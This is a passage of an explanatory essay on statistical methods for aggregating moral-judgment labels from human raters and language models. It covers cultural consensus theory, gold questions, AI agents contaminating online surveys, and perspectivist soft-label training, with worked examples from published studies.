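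The labels alone don't show which questions are misleading, and a latent-truth model would assign the same confidence to both kinds. Recruiting raters with different upbringings helps, because agreement between them is harder to explain by a shared influence. Where majorities from different backgrounds disagree, as national parliaments have on same-sex marriage and euthanasia, their answers can't all reflect the same moral truth.

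### A group's consensus as the target

The more modest defence claims only that a consensus answer can describe local norms, not moral truth. What counts as disrespectful at a funeral varies from place to place, but within one place there is usually an answer, which some residents know better than others and a newcomer could learn by asking around. Estimating that answer is useful to someone who wants a chatbot to follow local norms without taking a position on whether they are right.

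Anthropologists have a statistical method for this called cultural consensus theory. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, developed it for researchers who interview people about their culture without knowing which answers are correct according to that culture or who is well informed. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares the method to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

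Romney and colleagues make three assumptions: one answer key applies to everyone, people answer independently given that key, and each person's competence is the same for every question. Person i knows the answer with probability D_i, and otherwise guesses evenly among L options. This is MACE with an even guessing habit. If two people both know the answer, they match. Otherwise they match only by luck, with probability 1/L. So:

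P(i and j match) = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j)/L

Rearranging this gives the product of their competences from M_ij, the observed share of matching answers:

D_i D_j = (L × M_ij − 1)/(L − 1)

The right-hand side is the match rate corrected for guessing. One pair of people gives only the product of their two competences, but three people give three products, which is enough to find all three competences. For example, if the corrected match rates are 0.56 for the first and second person, 0.48 for the first and third, and 0.42 for the second and third, the first person's competence is √(0.56 × 0.48/0.42) = 0.8, and the other two have competences of 0.7 and 0.6. With more than three people, there are more equations than unknowns, and factor analysis finds the competences that fit best. For two options, each vote then gets the same weight as in the one-coin model.

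Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The competences they estimated from matches between the students' answers correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answer key. The answer key they estimated was wrong on one question, because most of the students believed that an actor called Burton had played Spartacus. This is an error if the aim is to find the truth, but the right result if the aim is to find out what the group believes.

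### Testing whether one answer key fits

Cultural consensus theory also includes a test of its first assumption, that everyone is answering from the same key. The researcher puts the corrected match rates in a square table, with one row and one column per rater, and calculates its *eigenvalues*. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern of agreement a separate factor explains. If the assumption holds, competence is the only factor that matters, so the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and every rater should have a positive *loading* on (association with) the first factor. For the students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

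Romney and colleagues then applied the test to interviews in which people in a Guatemalan town had sorted 27 diseases. For the question of which diseases are contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variance and the second 8%, and all the loadings were positive. But for the question of which diseases need hot remedies and which need cold ones, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative loadings. In case there were two cultures, Romney and colleagues reran the analysis on the other 12 people, but their answers also failed the test. A majority vote would still have produced an answer key for this question, but Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies. Earlier writers had often assumed that such beliefs were part of the culture.

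In the running example, two raters on the same side have a corrected match rate of 1. Two raters on opposite sides match on 20 of 40 answers, so their corrected match rate is 0. The table below compares this panel with three others, ignoring sampling noise and using 1 for each rater's match with themselves.

| Panel | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten raters with one shared view, each wrong at random on one answer in seven | 5.6 | 0.5 | 11 |
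| Seven attentive raters who agree and three who toss coins | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Running example: seven raters and three dissenters | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| The same ten raters with 40 more clear answers | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

The running example fails the test. Its second eigenvalue is large because the dissenters agree with each other, unlike coin-tossers, and the dissenters' loadings on the first factor are zero. So the test uses the overlap between raters that Dawid–Skene and MACE ignore. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.52 for both the first and third panels, even though their eigenvalues are very different. The average correlation between raters wouldn't help either, because in the running example it is 0.69, the same as Romney and colleagues report for the contagion data.

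The last row shows that a dataset with many easy items can pass the test even when raters have no consensus on the hard ones. After the researcher adds 40 clear answers, the first eigenvalue is four times the second and all the loadings are positive, so the panel looks like a single culture. But the raters are as divided as before on the 20 disputed answers.

The result also depends on the measure of agreement. Romney and colleagues mention covariance as an alternative that isn't distorted when some people favour one option. With covariance, the ratio for the original 40 answers rises from 2.3 to 3.0, and all the loadings are positive. The dissenters then look like lenient members of the same culture, much as they did under Dawid–Skene.

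Romney and colleagues say their model is for shared beliefs and that "preference" data need other models. The model may still apply to some moral topics. They cite work by Weller, Romney and Orr that measured how closely people's views matched the consensus on appropriate ways to discipline children, and used this to predict corporal punishment in families. Later versions of the theory allow several answer keys.

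### Language models as additional raters

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, used a latent-truth model to compare language models with human raters at detecting moral content. They combined three collections of labels, each based on Moral Foundations Theory:

| Texts | Human raters | Number of texts | Labels | Labels per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus) | 23 | 33,686 | 128,454 | 3.8 |
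| Passages from news articles | 654 | 54,867 | 73,001 | 1.3 |
| Reddit comments | 6 | 17,885 | 61,226 | 3.4 |

The hidden label for each foundation, such as care or loyalty, is whether the text expresses it. Skorski and Landowska fitted a version of Dawid–Skene with a weak prior that raters are right more often than not. They then added Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, one at a time, as an extra rater, and read each language model's error rates from its confusion matrix. Adding them separately was sensible because language models learn from much the same text, and if several on one panel made the same mistake, Dawid–Skene would treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

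On average, the language models missed 19.4% of the cases where a foundation was present according to the inferred label, while humans missed 52.7%. The models also reported a foundation in 16.1% of the cases where it was absent according to that label, compared with 10.1% for humans. Skorski and Landowska conclude that language models "consistently outperform human annotators" and typically rank in the top 25%. Their own results include exceptions, such as the task of judging whether a Reddit comment had any moral content, where DeepSeek and Llama were at the 14th percentile, which appears to mean last out of seven.

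The main objection is that this comparison is circular, because the researchers inferred the correct labels from a pool that included labels from the language model they were testing. Suppose that one of three human raters marks a text as expressing care, that all the raters have the average error rates above, and that a fifth of texts actually express care.

| Labels used | Probability that the text expresses care |
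|---|---|
| Three humans, one of whom marks care | 29% |
| The same, plus a language model that marks care | 67% |
| The same, plus a language model that doesn't | 9% |

If the language model marks care, the inferred label becomes "care" and two humans are counted as having missed it. If it doesn't, the inferred label stays "no care" and one human is counted as raising a false alarm. Either way, the language model agrees with the inferred label, which is the standard. This is a bigger worry for the news passages, which averaged only 1.3 human labels each, so the language model often supplied about half of the evidence for the correct label.

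The results are still informative. A language model that labelled at random would have scored poorly, because its labels wouldn't fit with anyone else's. The high scores suggest that the language models' labels fit the overall pattern better than a typical human's do. But they don't establish that the humans "systematically underdetect genuine moral signals", as Skorski and Landowska put it, because the humans may have wanted clearer evidence before marking a foundation as present. A language model's score also depends on who else is in the pool. Skorski and Landowska concede this when they suggest that the language models' errors were less balanced on the news passages because so many of the raters there were conservative or biased.

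One could avoid the circularity by inferring the labels from human raters alone, or by checking them against an outside standard. Skorski and Landowska had an independent expert review selected posts where the language models found much more moral content than the humans did, and the expert agreed with the models in most cases. But there was only one expert, and checking only those posts doesn't show whether the models or the humans would be right where the humans found more.

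Some of the examples are also debatable. One post asks why the owner of a missing cat hasn't reported the theft to the police, and Claude marked it as expressing authority because it appeals to the police. No human rater had found any moral language in it, and one could reasonably label it either way.

Skorski and Landowska have a good reply to the broader complaint that moral questions have no correct labels. Their raters were detecting moral language, which is closer to a factual task than giving a moral verdict. A rater can sometimes point out a phrase that another missed, and better guidelines could settle where to draw the line. The assumption of one correct label is therefore much more plausible here, at least for texts with a single natural reading. The circularity remains, however, because the answer key depends partly on the system being tested, which would be just as much of a problem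 if the raters were labeling bird photographs.

### A consensus among language models

Researchers who combine verdicts can't give this reply. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Several language models scored the narrator's behaviour from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable) under five headings: justice, virtue, deontology (judging acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism (judging them by total benefit) and common sense.

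Yuan and colleagues say that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers, and that they want a shared reference point that puts "coherence over correctness". But their statistical model contains a hidden label, φ, which is either 1 (acceptable) or 0 (immoral) for each dilemma and heading. A language model's score comes from a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1, with its own centre μ₁ and spread σ₁ if φ is 1, or μ₀ and σ₀ if φ is 0. EM alternates between estimating φ and estimating the curves, as in Dawid–Skene. The "collective opinion" is the resulting probability that φ is 1.

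The method deals well with careless raters. Yuan and colleagues took a panel of four real models and added a fake one that gave scores of 0 or 1 at random. When they averaged the scores, the fake model matched the collective verdict better than any real model did, because its extreme scores dominated the average. With the EM method, the real models' agreement with the collective verdict hardly changed when the fake model joined. This is good evidence for weighting raters by reliability, though the experiment tested a careless rater, not a dissenting one.

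The yes-or-no hidden label is harder to reconcile with the paper's premise. The instructions asked each language model to estimate how likely the public was to see the behaviour as moral or immoral. If the public is evenly split, 0.5 is the right score, but the statistical model treats it as a noisy reading of 0 or 1. Yuan and colleagues expected a well-calibrated model's curves to be centred near 1 and 0. The actual centres were 0.66 and 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, and 0.53 and 0.40 for Llama 2 13B.

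Because the statistical model multiplies the evidence from each rater, it turns small differences near the middle of the scale into confident verdicts. With the published curves for the four-model panel, four scores of 0.45 imply a 22% probability that the behaviour is acceptable, while four scores of 0.55 imply 95%. If the goal is coherence, a more natural hidden quantity would be a number between 0 and 1 that each language model estimates with some error. Four scores of 0.55 would then give a consensus of about 0.55.

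The choice also affects how Yuan and colleagues treat a language model that disagrees. They distinguish plausible alternative viewpoints from misunderstanding, but they identified misunderstanding by a low F1 score, which here measures agreement with the collective verdict from 0 to 100. A model that understood the question but disagreed with the verdict would also score low. Llama 2 scored 37.7 on deontology, below the random fake model's 49.6. Yuan and colleagues then trained Llama 2's representation of the word "deontology" towards the consensus, and its score rose to 59.0.

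Much of the original gap seems to have come from neutral answers. When Yuan and colleagues counted scores exactly on the threshold of 0.5 as acceptable instead of immoral, Llama 2 scored 56.6 without any training. That improvement is nearly as large as the one from training.

When the panel consisted of four versions of Llama, they agreed little and the training failed. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that their method "does not fabricate a consensus where none exists". But EM still gives a probability for every dilemma with such a panel, and the low F1 scores and failed training were what revealed the problem. A version of the eigenvalue test for continuous scores might have revealed it before they calculated any verdicts.

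Yuan and colleagues also compared the collective verdicts with human labels for 400 dilemmas. The verdicts matched the labels on 56% of dilemmas for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism. Agreement was higher, at 68% and 78% respectively, on the dilemmas that people rated as totally moral or totally immoral. These figures suggest that the consensus among language models is a poor guide to what people think about the harder cases, but they don't refute a method that only claims to find that consensus.

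In one dilemma, an uncle traded in his nephews' Xbox after they had neglected school and ignored repeated warnings. Groups of raters from Asia and Europe both judged this acceptable, but the language models' consensus was that it was immoral. Yuan and colleagues say that the models' collective judgment can still offer "valuable alternative perspectives" in such cases. When Llama 2 disagreed with the other language models, they retrained it, although they could have said the same of its judgments.

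## Gold questions: testing raters on answers fixed in advance

A latent-truth model scores raters by how well their labels fit everyone else's, so it can treat a shared error as the truth. Gold questions add a standard from outside the panel, because researchers fix the answers in advance.

Researchers can use gold questions before and during the paid work. Raters first take a qualification test, and those who score below the pass mark aren't hired. Researchers then mix more gold questions into the work, disguised as ordinary items, so that raters can't be careful only on the test. If a rater's score falls too low, researchers may drop the rater, discard some of the rater's labels or require retraining.

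In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026) tested raters both before and during the main work. The 14 raters, all undergraduates from Bangladesh, labelled about 200,000 Facebook and YouTube comments from the July 2024 uprising there as positive, neutral or negative. To qualify, they needed a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.65, and all 14 passed, scoring from 0.66 to 0.81. During the main work, 2% of the items were gold questions. Raters who fell below the required agreement had to stop, retrain on the kinds of comment they found difficult and qualify again, while the researchers reviewed the affected labels.

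Each comment had two raters, so the average rater labelled about 28,500 comments and, at a rate of 2%, answered roughly 570 gold questions. That is plenty for judging a rater overall, but a batch of 100 comments would contain only about two, too few to detect an afternoon of poor work.

Retraining makes sense here because most mistakes probably came from misreading a comment or the guidelines. One commenter wrote "Ah, what a matter of pride!" under a headline about a prime minister's former servant who had become enormously rich. The guidelines count sarcasm as negative, so a rater who took the comment literally mislabeled it, whatever their politics.

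### What a gold question tests

Gold questions differ in what they test, and a wrong answer is evidence of carelessness for only some of them.

| What it tests | Example | Where the key comes from | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | "Choose 'yes' for both questions on this item" | The instruction itself | The rater didn't read it, slipped or has trouble with the language |
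| Understanding of the instructions | "Should you rate the comment or the post above it?" | The task instructions | A misunderstanding, possibly because the instructions are unclear |
| Knowledge of a written rule | "Does this post break the harassment policy?" | Whoever has authority over the rule | The rater misread the rule or followed their own opinion |
| Verdict on a clear moral case | "May a chatbot help someone poison a neighbour?" | Near-unanimous agreement among careful people | Usually carelessness, occasionally a very unusual view |
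| Verdict on a disputed moral case | "May a chatbot help someone write a white lie?" | The researchers' own view, or a majority's | Disagreement with whoever wrote the key |

Attention checks are the easiest gold questions to defend, because following an instruction doesn't require a moral view. But failing one doesn't always show a lack of effort. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes a researcher, Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money. Their labels may be useless, but translating the instructions might fix some of them, which it wouldn't do for raters who never read anything.

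If many raters fail the same question about the instructions, the instructions are probably at fault. When a question tests a written rule, the rule's owner can decide the right answer, so it's fair to fail a rater who disagrees with the rule and ignores it.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention and agreement do not always go together. The researchers recruited eight people to label comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties. Raters said whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Some items were attention checks that told the rater which answers to select. These made up about ten of every 100 items in the qualification test, five in the pilot and three in the main round.

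The pass mark was 80%. One rater got two out of three checks right and had to leave. With only three checks, this pass mark allows no mistakes, so a rater with a 90% chance of getting each check right would fail 27% of the time.

Hakimi and colleagues also excluded a rater who passed the attention checks but agreed poorly with the others about which comments were negative, with an average kappa of 0.13. The rater may have been careless between checks, misunderstood the question, or drawn the line between criticising a policy and attacking a group in an unusual place. Passing the checks makes only carelessness less likely. Asking the rater to explain a few labels might have helped distinguish between the other two explanations. Hakimi and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't screen for political orientation, which may affect how people read such comments.

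Some of the six remaining raters also disagreed substantially. In the main round, kappa between pairs ranged from 0.22 to 0.59 for the same question. It's not obvious that 0.13 in a 50-item test is low enough to indicate poor work rather than a difference of opinion.

### The pass mark in the running example

Suppose the researchers in the running example test everyone on ten gold questions with a pass mark of eight. If three of the questions use disputed answers marked in advance as "unacceptable", a dissenter who reads every word and gets the other seven right still scores 7 and fails. If all ten are clear, the same dissenter scores 10.

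A rater who answers by tossing a coin has the same chance of passing either test. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, 45 have eight right, 10 have nine right and one has all ten right, so the chance is 56/1,024, or about 5.5%.

| Rater | Ten clear questions | Seven clear and three disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven in the majority | Scores 10 | Scores 10 |
| Dissenter | Scores 10 | Scores 7 and fails |
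| Tosses a coin | Passes 5.5% of the time | Passes 5.5% of the time |
| Reads a third of the answers, clicks "acceptable" on the rest | Passes 21% of the time | Passes 10% of the time |

The last row assumes that the key is "acceptable" for five of the ten clear questions and four of the seven in the mixed test, and that the lazy rater shares the majority's views when they do read. Dawid–Skene and MACE couldn't distinguish this rater from a dissenter. Ten clear gold questions usually can, because the dissenter gets all of them right. The mixed test also separates them, but it wrongly favors the lazy rater, who sometimes passes, over the dissenter, who never does.

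A longer test makes it harder to pass by guessing, but it doesn't help a rater who disagrees with the answer key on disputed questions. With 20 two-choice questions and a pass mark of 16, a rater who tosses a coin for each answer has only a 0.6% chance of passing. But if six of the 20 questions are disputed, a rater who disagrees with the key on those six and matches it on the rest scores 70% and still fails.

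A researcher could easily make this mistake, because the simplest way to produce gold questions is to draw items at random from the dataset and use the majority label as the key. In the running example, half the answers are disputed, so a random ten would contain five disputed ones on average. A dissenter would pass only if the draw contained two or fewer, which has a probability of 3.2%, lower than the coin-tosser's chance of passing.

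Giving MACE clear gold questions as control items, instead of using them to exclude people, wouldn't protect the dissenters either. The model has already inferred the right labels for those items, and it would still treat the dissenters' verdicts on the other 20 as guesses.

### Keys written by researchers and by language models

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers asked people to compare pieces of text written by a language model. They gave their contractor, Scale AI, about 100 example comparisons of their own, but noted that such questions have no unambiguous correct answer and that low agreement made it harder to check the raters' work.

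*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Applicants marked which texts were sensitive and ranked the model's answers, and the researchers compared these labels with their own. Applicants also wrote answers for the model to imitate, which the researchers graded. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their labels and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but treated both as soft cutoffs. They selected about 40 contractors.

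Part of this screening tests whether raters can spot sensitive texts. They don't need to share the researchers' views to do this, and a rater who misses such texts is unsuitable for the job. Ranking answers is closer to making a moral judgment, because the better answer to a sensitive question may depend on the rater's values.

Who a 75% cutoff excludes depends on how many of the test items are disputed. Suppose a researcher who shares the majority's views had written the key in the running example. A dissenter would agree with the key only on the clear items, so they would reach 75% only if at most a quarter of the items were disputed. A reader who knows the cutoff but not the test items can't tell whether the screening removed careless applicants or applicants who disagreed with OpenAI's staff.

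Ouyang and colleagues describe their aim as training models to do what "a given set of humans" want. They chose raters partly for agreement with themselves, so they helped decide which humans those were. They acknowledge that the question of whom a model is aligned to is extremely important. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values for their models, reports no further information about how OpenAI selected raters for GPT-4 and its follow-up work.

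A more recent design takes its answer key from language models. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 4,750 questions and answers on public issues such as migration, religion and gender equality, in 14 languages. Native speakers judged whether the values in each answer were appropriate. For every combination of language and topic, Chen and colleagues included ten anchors, which were answers that three language models had all judged inappropriate beforehand. In each language, the native speakers had to judge more than 95% of the anchors inappropriate, so with all seven topics they could miss at most three of 70.

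Chen and colleagues had a language model play people from ten national backgrounds, and some pairs of characters agreed on fewer than 70% of 500 answers. They therefore gave the native speakers separate criteria for issues with an established consensus and issues without one. Where there was no consensus, an answer could fail for pushing one side or leaving out important perspectives. The anchors thus test knowledge of a written rule as well as moral judgment, which makes a fixed answer key easier to justify.

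The correct answer for every anchor is "inappropriate", so a speaker who marked everything inappropriate would score 100%. Chen and colleagues had also selected ten answers per group that all three models found appropriate, and using these as anchors too would have caught such a speaker. Their other checks offer some protection, since a second speaker judged every item, a third settled disagreements, and speakers had to say which criterion an answer had failed.

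It's also unclear how far agreement among three language models shows that a case is clear to people in 14 language communities, since the models learned from overlapping text and may share its assumptions. If native speakers in one country judged 10% of the anchors differently, the audit would count this as poor annotation, even though it might be a cultural difference that the benchmark was meant to accommodate. One of the three models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, was also later tested on the benchmark, so its answers were used to check the annotators whose labels it then had to match.

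### What clear cases leave open

The obvious remedy is to use only clear cases as gold questions. Answering them correctly is good evidence of attention. A rater who reads a third of the answers and clicks "acceptable" on the rest would have only a 1 in 243 chance of getting all ten clear questions right. If a rater with a perfect score later calls a disputed answer acceptable, laziness isn't a very good explanation.

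A rater who passes the gold questions may still answer some harder items carelessly. Clear cases are often short, and a rater may read those properly but skim a long dilemma about a family inheritance. Gold questions should therefore resemble the harder items in length and layout.

The bigger limitation is that all ten raters in the running example would score 10 out of 10, so the test cannot show whether the seven or the three judge the disputed answers better.

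With factual questions, researchers can check whether people who do well on easy items also do well on hard ones, because they can find the answers to the hard ones in other ways. If the item is a blurred photograph of a bird, they can ask an ornithologist or find a sharper picture. The same check on disputed moral cases would require the answers that researchers are asking the raters for.

Raters who judge clear cases well may not judge harder ones well. Most clear cases require raters to recognise a wrong that nearly everyone recognises. Harder cases tend to require weighing one consideration against another, such as a friend's feelings against their interest in knowing the truth. Someone who follows the rule "never lie" will get the clear cases of fraud right, but may be a poor judge of what to tell a frightened child.

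A clear case can also have the wrong answer key if nearly everyone in a society has learned the same prejudice. The few raters who have rejected it will then fail the gold questions. Keeping only cases on which people from very different backgrounds agree reduces this risk, but it leaves fewer gold questions, and the remaining ones will be even less like the disputed items.

### Choosing judges without looking at their verdicts

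The philosopher John Rawls faced a similar problem in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted to find moral principles by studying the judgments of competent people, so he needed a way to tell who was competent. Choosing people for giving the right verdicts or holding the right principles would have been circular, because their judgments were supposed to be evidence for the principles.

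Rawls listed characteristics of competent judges that make a person likely to come to know something. Such judges have at least normal intelligence, and they know ordinary facts about the world as well as the facts of the case. They look for reasons on both sides, are willing to reconsider and try to allow for their own biases. They can also imagine what each interest at stake means to the person who has it, and they consider it as carefully as if it were their own. Rawls contrasted this approach with ideologies that reserve moral knowledge for a particular race, class or institution.

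Researchers could turn several of these characteristics into gold questions, such as who would be worse off because of an action or what the person knew at the time. The raters' answers in *Moral Safety in LLMs* suggest that a question about someone's interests can have a clear answer even when the moral verdict doesn't. Researchers could also repeat an item to see whether a rater answers the same way, which doesn't require a correct moral answer. An attentive rater could pass all of these checks while disagreeing with most other raters about the moral verdict.

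Other characteristics are harder to test fairly. One could ask raters for the best reason against their own verdict, but whoever grades the answers may find unfamiliar reasons unreasonable. Written answers also favour educated people who express themselves well. Rawls wanted to avoid this kind of bias, and he explicitly required no more than normal intelligence.

Rawls also set conditions on the judgments themselves, including that judges must not face punishment for deciding a case one way rather than the other. Gold questions on disputed cases break this condition. Crowdworkers who suspect that the work contains such questions have a reason to give the answer they think the researchers want, because they can lose the job over a bad score. Besides failing some dissenters, the questions may therefore lead others to pass by hiding their views.

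A judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges have mostly reached the same verdict on similar cases. Rawls thought it unreasonable to be confident in a judgment that competent people dispute. He also preferred cases that aren't especially difficult. In the running example, he would presumably keep all ten raters but set aside the 20 disputed answers, then look for principles that explain the verdicts on the 20 clear ones. The 7–3 vote wouldn't settle any of the disputed answers, but those principles might settle some of them.

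### When a chatbot takes the test

Researchers who use attention checks assume that whoever follows the instruction is a person who has read it. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that these checks were designed to catch human inattention and misunderstanding, but language models reliably follow complex instructions. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of data-quality checks, including instruction-following tasks and logic puzzles.

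This shows what an agent can do, but researchers disagree about how many real respondents are agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents, on 211 people who took the survey in person and on respondents from seven platforms. Only five tests separated people from agents well, and the attention check wasn't one of them. The five included checks for unusual typing patterns, hidden instructions that only a machine would read, and questions that are hard for people but easy for a language model.

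Only 2.4% of in-person participants failed any of these five tests. On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which wasn't significantly different from the in-person rate, to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of these respondents may have pasted text or looked up answers.

A preprint funded by Prolific gives lower estimates. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, its detection tool flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that warnings like Westwood's are overstated and treat different risks as one, though one of them works for Prolific and another has advised it. Both sets of estimates suggest that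 the problem is much worse on Mechanical Turk, the source of many older moral datasets.

Attention checks still help catch people who don't read and simple scripts that fill in forms. The flagged responses in the Prolific preprint were low in consistency and comprehension, which is more typical of such scripts than of chatbots. Chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly all the quality measures. Passing a check therefore no longer shows that a person read the item, let alone that the answer is that person's own moral view.

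The harder case is a real person who asks a chatbot for help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't prove that they all used a chatbot, but it is worrying. Zhang and colleagues concede that their tests may miss people who only use a language model to improve their own answers. A moral label may be even harder to check than a written answer, because a rater can show the dilemma to a chatbot on their phone and click on its verdict without typing anything into the survey.

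Such a rater would probably do well on gold questions about clear cases, and especially well on the anchors in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, because language models wrote the answer key. Chen and colleagues forbade their native speakers to use language models, but the anchors could hardly detect anyone who broke the rule.

Filtering out suspected AI use can also change the moral opinions in the data. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Removing those who failed lowered the Mechanical Turk average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person group's average. Zhang and colleagues infer that AI responses had inflated the ratings. This may well be right, but people who see nothing wrong with using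 AI in surveys are also more likely to use it. Some of the removed ratings may therefore have been sincere, in which case the corrected average understates how acceptable people on the platform find the practice.

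## The case for keeping the disagreement

Gold questions can't show whose verdicts on the disputed answers are better, and supporters of *perspectivism* think a dataset doesn't need to settle this. In the running example, the dataset can record all ten labels for every answer and leave the 7–3 split as it is.

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021), Basile, Cabitza and colleagues argue that machine learning should move away from datasets with one "gold standard" label per item and toward methods that draw on the opinions of everyone who labelled each item. They recommend this for medical decisions as well as for more obviously subjective tasks.

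Whatever one believes about moral truth, keeping every label preserves information that aggregation discards. When ten raters split seven to three, anyone who has all their labels can take a majority vote or fit Dawid–Skene, but nobody can recover the ten labels from the result. Even someone who is sure the seven are right loses little by publishing the other three labels, though detailed records can make it harder to protect raters' privacy.

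Perspectivists also claim that disagreement is informative. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, think researchers often miss this because "bias" has two meanings. If researchers treat the panel's average as the truth, a rater who is far from it is statistically biased, but not necessarily prejudiced. The rater may belong to the community that a comment is about and understand the comment better than the other raters do, in which case the average may reflect prejudice.

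Majority labels can also be inconsistent even when every rater is consistent. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, give the example of two sentences that contain the same offensive phrase but go to different panels, which reach opposite verdicts. Suppose a random three of the ten raters in the running example label each disputed answer. Dissenters form the majority on 18% of these panels, so two disputed answers get different majority labels about 30% of the time. Training a model on these labels would teach it to distinguish between answers that every rater judged the same way.

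### Training a model on the split

The simplest way to use the disagreement is to train a model to predict the label distribution. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce a *loss*, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ_k p_k ln q_k

Here q_k is the probability that the model gives to label k. In ordinary training, p_k is 1 for the majority label and 0 for the others. With *soft targets*, p_k is the share of raters who chose label k. For a disputed answer in the running example, these shares are 0.7 for "unacceptable" and 0.3 for "acceptable". If the model predicts exactly those shares, the loss is:

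−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61

| Predicted probability of "unacceptable" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.39 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of that label, but with the split, the loss is lowest when the model predicts 70%. A prediction of 99% then has a higher loss than a prediction of 50%. Researchers can get the same effect by treating each of the ten labels as a separate training example, because the ten losses add up to ten times the loss for the split.

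The evidence that keeping the disagreement produces better models is mixed. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) compared training methods on six datasets. Soft targets did better than single labels, even labels from experts, when each item had many judgments from good raters. Otherwise, a combination of single labels and soft targets generally did best at predicting the single correct label. All six datasets covered tasks the paper calls "objective", such as identifying parts of speech or objects in tiny photographs. Uma and colleagues left out tasks like judging offensiveness, although they think these pose the most serious challenge to the idea of one correct label.

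### Predicting a community's verdicts

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) tried soft targets on moral verdicts in *Scruples*. They collected 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Commenters answer that the poster is in the wrong, the other person is, everybody is, or nobody is, or they say they need more information. The dataset has 626,714 of these verdicts, with a median of eight per anecdote, and the task is to predict the share of commenters who gave each verdict.

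As the calculation above shows, even a perfect prediction has a loss above zero when people disagree. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the lowest loss that any model could achieve. They assumed that each verdict has a true share of support for each anecdote, and that each commenter's verdict is a random draw from those shares. They used all the anecdotes to estimate how common different sets of shares are, and combined this with each anecdote's own verdicts to estimate which shares were plausible for it. They then averaged the loss of a model that predicts the true shares. In simulations, the estimate was within 0.1% of the right value for data like theirs, and within 1.1% when each item had only three labels.

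| Prediction on new anecdotes | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for all five verdicts | 1.609 |
| RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, trained on majority verdicts | 1.046 |
| RoBERTa trained on all the verdicts | 1.030 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.742 |

Using all the verdicts helped, but it closed only about 5% of the gap between the majority-vote model and the best possible score. Before comparing the models, Lourie and colleagues corrected every model's probabilities for overconfidence, which probably helped the majority-vote model too. They suspect the models mostly struggled to follow complicated stories. If so, a newer language model would presumably do better with either kind of label.

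The version trained on all the verdicts can also distinguish disagreement among people from uncertainty about how they will split. If an ordinary model gives "the author is wrong" a probability of 50%, it might be predicting an even split, or a unanimous verdict whose direction is unclear. Lourie and colleagues' model outputs a positive number for each verdict. With two verdicts, outputs of 7 and 3 mean a predicted share of 70%, give or take 14 percentage points, while outputs of 70 and 30 mean 70%, give or take 5. More evidence of a 70% share narrows the range around 70%, whereas it would push a Dawid–Skene posterior close to certainty in one verdict.

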